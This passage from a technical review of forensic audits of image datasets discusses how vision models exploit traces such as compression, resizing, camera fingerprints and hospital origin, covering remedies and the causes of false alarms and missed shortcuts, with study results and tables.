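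They also developed a remedy for encoders that other groups have already trained. It adds a linear layer f that maps the frozen encoder's representation x to f(x). A classifier h first learns to identify the JPEG setting from f(x). Training then adjusts f to make h's predictions as uncertain as possible and to move representations of images with the same setting apart, while keeping f(x) close to x. The two steps alternate ten times. Training needs only ordinary images recompressed with known settings.

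The table compares the remedies on a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Interference is the gap in percentage points between the favourable and unfavourable cases, so it directly measures how much the model relies on the trace.

| Measure | Usual training | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe names the JPEG setting (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
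| Interference from JPEG compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Each remedy lowered accuracy by about one point, and together they lowered it by 1.7. The linear layer reduced interference from resizing and camera type even though it was trained using only JPEG settings. When interference had almost disappeared, a probe could still identify the JPEG setting better than chance, so a remedy can stop a model from relying on a trace without erasing it completely.

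Augmentation also improved accuracy on unusual test pictures, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This is weak evidence that traces had caused the earlier errors, because training on greyscale pictures could help a network recognise black-and-white sketches even if traces had played no part in those errors.

On widely used encoders such as CLIP, the linear layer kept ordinary accuracy the same or slightly improved it. On unusual test pictures, it helped the encoders most sensitive to traces but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2. An auditor should therefore measure how much an encoder relies on traces before applying the layer.

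### Removing the hospital from pathology models

Removing source information has had mixed effects on diagnosis in pathology. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) added a small trainable network to frozen pathology encoders. One classifier learned to identify the disease from this network's output, and another learned to identify the hospital. Zhang and Luber reversed the hospital classifier's error signal before it reached the added network, so that network learned to make the hospital harder to identify.

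The test used 4,029 patches from four hospitals, showing two types of breast cancer. With the encoder UNI, the AUC for the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease AUC also fell for eight of the nine other encoders that could be compared fairly. An eleventh encoder, CONCH, scored 1.0 throughout, but it had helped to select the patches. The decreases were small, but a stronger penalty on hospital information made them larger.

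Two alternatives did worse with UNI. Randomly distorting colours reduced the hospital AUC only to 0.914 and the disease AUC to 0.920. Aligning the hospitals' representations with a method based on canonical correlation analysis reduced the hospital AUC to 0.450, but it also destroyed the diagnostic information, reducing the disease AUC to 0.470.

The low hospital scores may exaggerate how much information the adversarial method removed. They appear to come from the classifier used in the adversarial training, and a newly trained classifier might recover more. With the encoder MUSK, the hospital AUC was exactly 0.5 in every run, which is what a classifier scores if it gives the same answer for every image. The test slides also came from the same four hospitals as the training slides, so the results don't show whether the method improves diagnosis elsewhere.

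Fine-tuning the encoder itself has produced better results. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that the PathoROB robustness index rose for all ten encoders tested, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. In one test, Phikon-v2's representations grouped tissue by medical centre before fine-tuning and by the presence of cancer afterwards, although the fine-tuning had used no images from the five centres in the test.

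The average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6, and every encoder improved. But on other tasks, UNI2-h's accuracy with a linear classifier fell from 86.3% to 85.5%, H0-mini did slightly worse overall on a benchmark of patch-level tasks, and GenBio-PathFM became slightly worse at predicting gene activity.

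## Where forensic audits give wrong answers

An audit gives a false alarm when it reports a trace as a shortcut, but the model cannot detect the trace or does not use it. It misses a shortcut when it reports no problem in a dataset or model even though a trace predicts the label. Developers who act on a false alarm may discard good images or erase signs of disease along with the supposed trace. A missed shortcut stays in place until the model fails on new data. Both errors have several causes. For example, an auditor may raise a false alarm after mistaking a pattern that many phones share for one phone's fingerprint.

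### The wrong trace or the wrong size

An auditor may group the original files of a dataset by sensor fingerprint (PRNU) and find that one camera took most of the positive pictures. If the model receives pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, a warning that it may have learned the fingerprint is a false alarm, because the fingerprint does not survive at that size. The grouping is still useful, since the same camera may leave other traces that do survive.

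An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of finding no fingerprint in the small pictures and concluding that nothing distinguishes the cameras. The network in *Beyond PRNU* still told phones apart at this size, though it may have used what their owners had photographed rather than the phones' traces. Similarly, if an auditor had removed the sensor fingerprint from the shampoo pictures and seen no change in the predictions, they might have cleared that network of using camera traces, although it probably relied on the phones' own processing. Auditors can avoid this mistake by testing for several kinds of trace on images of the size the model receives.

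A fingerprint test can also miss matches at full resolution. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) compared fingerprints made from the same pictures after different programs had processed them. The difference in processing lowered the correlation between fingerprints by 62% on average. In windows of 128 × 128 pixels, the median match score fell by 41%, and the share of true matches found fell by 17% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. In windows of 1024 × 1024 pixels, standard programs had little effect, but neural network pipelines still affected the results. An audit could therefore count one camera as two if a photographer develops some raw files in Lightroom and lets the camera process the rest. Comparing large areas helps, as does making the reference fingerprint from pictures processed the same way as the one being tested.

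Some cameras shift the fingerprint within the image. The Fujifilm J50, for example, reportedly shifts it sideways by seven pixels depending on the exposure time. The standard test measures correlation only at zero shift, so it would miss these matches unless the analyst also tried small shifts.

### Forensic classifiers with shortcuts of their own

Many audits depend on a network that recognises cameras or generated images, and this network can itself learn accidental features of its training data, such as the orientation of the pictures. In *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, Lorch and Böhme (2024) rotated photographs by random multiples of 90 degrees, then made matching fakes by passing them through the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A network trained on these pairs classified all the test pictures correctly. When Lorch and Böhme rotated the test pictures by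 90 degrees, its accuracy fell to 67%.

After rotation, the network still classified every photograph as real but detected only 35% of the fakes. The autoencoder leaves a fine pattern along the vertical axis of the frequency spectrum and none along the horizontal one, so rotation moves the pattern to a part of the spectrum where the network had not learned to detect it. The orientation of the scenes cannot explain the drop, because the training photographs already had random orientations. The weakness depends on the generator, though. The network still detected 97.9% of the rotated fakes from DALL·E Mini's autoencoder.

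Lorch and Böhme trained a network to detect messages hidden in JPEG pictures. Rotating the test pictures raised the share of message-free pictures it wrongly flagged from 8% to 37%. JPEG compression is a likely cause, because the standard quantisation table treats horizontal and vertical detail differently. When they used a table that exaggerated this difference, a detector that was right 89% of the time on upright pictures did no better than guessing on rotated ones.

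Rotation harmed camera recognition less, lowering accuracy on pictures from 27 phones from 94.1% to 84.5%. Adding rotated pictures to the training data almost removed the problem, giving 93.2% on upright pictures and 92.9% on rotated ones. Many phones store an upright photograph sideways, with a metadata tag that specifies how to turn it. A script that turns the pixels also turns the compression traces, so the problem can affect ordinary datasets.

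The position of the JPEG grid can cause a similar failure. Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues (2020), in *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression*, trained four networks to recognise 28 camera models from patches of JPEG pictures. Some patches were aligned with the JPEG blocks, and others started at a random pixel. Networks trained on aligned patches and tested on random ones were right at most 71% of the time. Accuracy was above 88% for every other combination of training and test patches, so training on randomly positioned patches prevents the failure.

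Compression quality mattered even more. When the training set had no compressed pictures, accuracy on compressed test pictures could fall below 20%. It rose above 85% when Mandelli and colleagues compressed half of the training pictures at quality 50. Training at this one low setting also helped the networks handle milder compression.

The same tests hardly changed the accuracy of networks that recognise objects and scenes. A forensic classifier can therefore fail on pictures that an ordinary model handles easily, and its failure is poor evidence that the trace is gone. The recognition networks' stable accuracy does not prove that they made no use of compression, because no class in the experiment had its own compression setting.

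### Scenes that give away the camera

Forensic networks can also identify a camera from the scenes it photographed instead of the traces it left. If one phone's pictures come from a holiday in Rome and another's from an office in New York, a network can tell the phones apart by the buildings. An audit would then report a camera trace that may not exist.

Hadwiger and Riess, in *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, measured this effect on VISION, a public collection in which each phone photographed different things. They first divided the pictures at random, so near-identical shots from one phone could end up in both the training and the test set, and a network identified the phone for 99.2% of the test pictures. When they instead split each phone's pictures by date, so that the training and test sets covered different periods, accuracy fell to 93.9%. For copies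 sent through WhatsApp, the same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on altered pictures from 92.4% to 72.4%.

The larger drop on the WhatsApp copies makes sense, because compression weakens the camera's traces but leaves the scene easy to recognise. Some of the decline could have another cause, such as a software update between the earlier and later pictures. Sorting by date also doesn't fully solve the problem if the owner kept returning to the same places.

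Researchers have therefore built collections in which every camera photographs the same things:

| Collection | Cameras | How it controls for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden Image Database | 73 | All cameras photographed the same 83 scenes |
| Forchheim Image Database | 27 phones | All phones photographed the same 143 scenes, and the test uses scenes that are absent from training |
| PRNU-Bench | 126 sensors | All cameras photographed one office, with reference and test pictures from opposite sides |

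An auditor can use these collections to check a forensic network before an audit, but not to correct the audited dataset. In that dataset, the auditor has to make sure that pictures of the same place, day or patient do not appear in both sets. Even when the scene explains the result, the alarm is only partly false, because the scene can also be a shortcut.

### The dispute over naming the dataset

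In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to tell which of several collections a picture came from, and took its success as a sign that the collections were biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger collections: YFCC, made up of Flickr pictures, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned pictures from the wider web. After training on a million pictures from each, a network named the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine learning experience averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training pictures without a time limit.

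Liu and He tested whether the network relied on faint technical differences, such as JPEG settings. They altered all the training and test pictures in one way at a time and retrained the network for each alteration.

| Change to all pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
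| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

They reasoned that such changes should disrupt compression and colour traces, so a network that still did well must be using something else. They also had evidence that the network had learned something about content. They took a network trained only to identify which of the three collections an image came from, and fitted a linear classifier to its representations. The classifier identified the correct ImageNet class 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the network had random weights.

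The corruption tests support this conclusion only if they remove every important trace. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, April 2026) argues that the tests leave traces of resizing. Most pictures around 100 pixels in size come from DataComp, while CC is the most common source of pictures around 640 pixels. A network that takes 224 × 224 pixel pictures therefore receives many enlarged pictures from DataComp and many reduced ones from CC.

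They trained three networks of their own on 10,000 pictures per collection, with accuracies between 84% and 87%, and ran three experiments.

One test used 1,000 generated abstract textures of 100 × 100 pixels and 1,000 of 640 × 640. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the small textures to DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the large ones to CC. This is good evidence that the networks respond to an image's original size, because the textures contain no objects or scenes. However, the effect was much weaker for the large textures. Textures are also so unlike photographs that the result does not show how much size matters for real pictures.

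**Resizing twice.** Shrinking every picture to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging it to 224 lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the drop to weaker resizing traces. But shrinking to 112 pixels also discards three quarters of the pixels the network would otherwise receive, including real detail. Liu and He drew the opposite conclusion from much the same operation, a reduction to 64 pixels.

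In one experiment, researchers resized each picture to 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these differences identified which collection a picture came from 88% to 89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves. But resizing mainly removes fine detail, so the differences contain the outlines of objects as well as artefacts. They also reveal the original size unusually clearly, because a 100-pixel picture loses almost nothing when it is enlarged and shrunk again. The experiment shows that this information is enough to identify the collection, but not that a network trained on ordinary pictures relies on it.

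The two teams also prepared their pictures differently. Liu and He first reduced any picture whose shorter side exceeded 500 pixels. For the test, they scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels and cropped the centre, which they argue kept the network from exploiting resolution "directly". These steps hide the picture's proportions and most differences among large pictures. But a picture whose shorter side is 100 pixels still has to be enlarged, so resizing traces could also have contributed to their 84.7%. The texture test would show whether they did, but Saleknia and Sabokrou ran it only on their own networks, not on Liu and He's.

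### Does clustering measure content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou measure the difference in content between the collections another way. They compute representations with the encoder DINOv2, sort them into three clusters without using the collections' names, and match each cluster to a collection so as to maximize accuracy. The highest accuracy is 47%, and they conclude that the collections differ far less in content than the 84.7% suggests.

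As a check, DataComp pictures were enlarged with a program that adds plausible detail. A linear classifier on the DINOv2 representations distinguished them from the originals 76.6% of the time. Clustering was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, so it did not detect a difference that had nothing to do with content.

The same check shows that clustering missed a difference present in the representations because other differences between the pictures were larger. It could miss a real difference in content for the same reason. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of beach and street pictures, but everyone in the first wears a hat and nobody in the second does. Two clusters would probably separate beaches from streets. Each cluster would then be half from each collection, so the measured accuracy would be 50%, even though the hats distinguish the collections.

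Using more clusters might reveal the hats. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten, and the agreement between clusters and collections stayed between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. This only partly answers the objection, because ten clusters are very few for the variety of pictures on the web.

Captions provide stronger evidence that the collections differ in content by considerably more than the clustering result suggests. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, one model described each picture, and a second model had to name the picture's collection from the description alone. The second model was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with longer ones. Captions contain no compression or resizing traces, although they might occasionally mention that a picture is blurred.

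Another experiment in the same study gives Saleknia and Sabokrou more support. The researchers cut pictures into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled the squares, which breaks up most objects. A network trained on the shuffled pictures was almost as accurate as one trained on intact pictures (82.0%). Small patches contain texture and colour as well as technical traces, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of resizing, but it shows that a network can do very well without recognising whole scenes.

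Both content and technical traces can thus identify the collection fairly well. Subtracting one accuracy from another would not show how much each contributes, because many pictures can be identified either way. A better test, which neither side ran, would select pictures of the same size and proportions from all three collections and retrain the network on them, as Grommelt and colleagues did for generated images. An auditor who relies on the corruption tests can miss a trace, because a model can stay accurate in these tests by using a trace that the corruptions leave in place. Attributing the whole result to resizing would be a false alarm, because content also identifies the collection.

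### Pictures that have passed through social networks

Social networks strip most metadata from uploaded pictures and usually resize and recompress them, so pictures collected from the web can appear to have lost the traces of their cameras. Hadwiger and Riess tested whether a network could still identify the phone that took an uploaded picture. They sent 3,851 photographs from 27 phones through five services and trained the same type of network in three ways. The table shows how often it identified the correct phone among 25 models, with one phone per model. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

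| Test pictures | Trained on originals | Trained on originals with random resizing and compression | Trained on copies from the same service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.1% | 98.0% | – |
| Facebook | 4.6% | 51.1% | 71.4% |
| Instagram | 5.6% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Telegram | 5.3% | 73.1% | 86.2% |
| Twitter | 9.8% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| WhatsApp | 6.8% | 72.9% | 90.4% |

An auditor with only the first network would conclude that the services had erased the cameras' traces. The last column shows that the auditor would have missed a surviving signal. The scenes cannot explain this result, because none of the test scenes were in the training data. Part of the signal may be the phone's original resolution, which determines how much the service has to shrink the picture, but a model could use that just as well.

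The copies in each row went through the same service, so a dataset whose files all have identical headers can still reveal its sources.

The best remedy is to train the forensic network on pictures with the same history as the dataset. If the history is unknown, randomly resizing and compressing the training pictures recovers much of the lost accuracy and only slightly reduces accuracy on originals. Training on copies from the wrong service helps much less: the network trained on Twitter copies identified the phone for only 21.9% of Facebook copies. Pictures that people have shared several times are even harder, because an auditor who records only the last service would group them with pictures shared once.

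### Deliberate removal and planting

Audits can also give wrong answers because people remove sensor fingerprints on purpose, for example to avoid being linked to illegal pictures. Some removal methods require the camera's fingerprint, while others alter the picture without it. Removal makes an audit miss that several pictures came from one camera. Planting a camera's fingerprint in a picture from another camera produces a false match.

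In *Image Anonymization Detection with Deep Handcrafted Features*, Bonettini, Güera and colleagues developed a detector for the removal of camera traces. It computes an image's noise residual, converts it to a frequency spectrum and passes the result to a neural network. They tested it on 600 photographs and two removal methods. The AUC was at least 0.991 when training and testing used the same removal method, and 0.957 and 0.974 when they used different ones. The detector also worked on a camera absent from the training data.

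Two anonymisation methods are too few to show that the detector would recognise newer ones. It also tended to label a picture as anonymised when the remaining fingerprint was weak, so ordinary editing could look like deliberate removal. The detector does not check for planted fingerprints.

In most datasets, accidents probably cause more wrong answers than sabotage does. Where someone has a motive to disguise where pictures came from, an auditor should check whether the fingerprint agrees with other evidence, such as the file header and the traces of the camera model.

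### Attributes that nobody listed

Dataset audits also miss shortcuts that depend on attributes nobody recorded or estimated. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare a related problem to Whac-A-Mole, because a network trained to tell datasets apart may switch to another superficial cue when developers suppress one.

ImageNetV2 shows how hard such differences are to anticipate. Its creators tried to repeat the exact process that had produced ImageNet's validation pictures, and the two sets look very similar. Yet when Liu and He trained a network on only 8,000 pictures from each, it correctly identified which set a picture came from 81.8% of the time. They did not determine which differences the network relied on.

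An auditor can use the same kind of test to search for unlisted attributes, by training a network to distinguish batches of pictures that have the same label but came from different folders, months or suppliers. If the network succeeds, the batches differ in some way. The auditor then checks whether the label is more common in some batches than in others, and alters the pictures to narrow down the cause. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three parts, and a network trained to tell them apart did no better than chance on new pictures.

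This test can produce many false alarms, because most differences between batches are unrelated to the label. It also fails if every batch contains only one class, or if the unlisted attribute varies within batches. Inspecting the images by hand is still worthwhile, because Zech and colleagues found the reversed X-rays that way.
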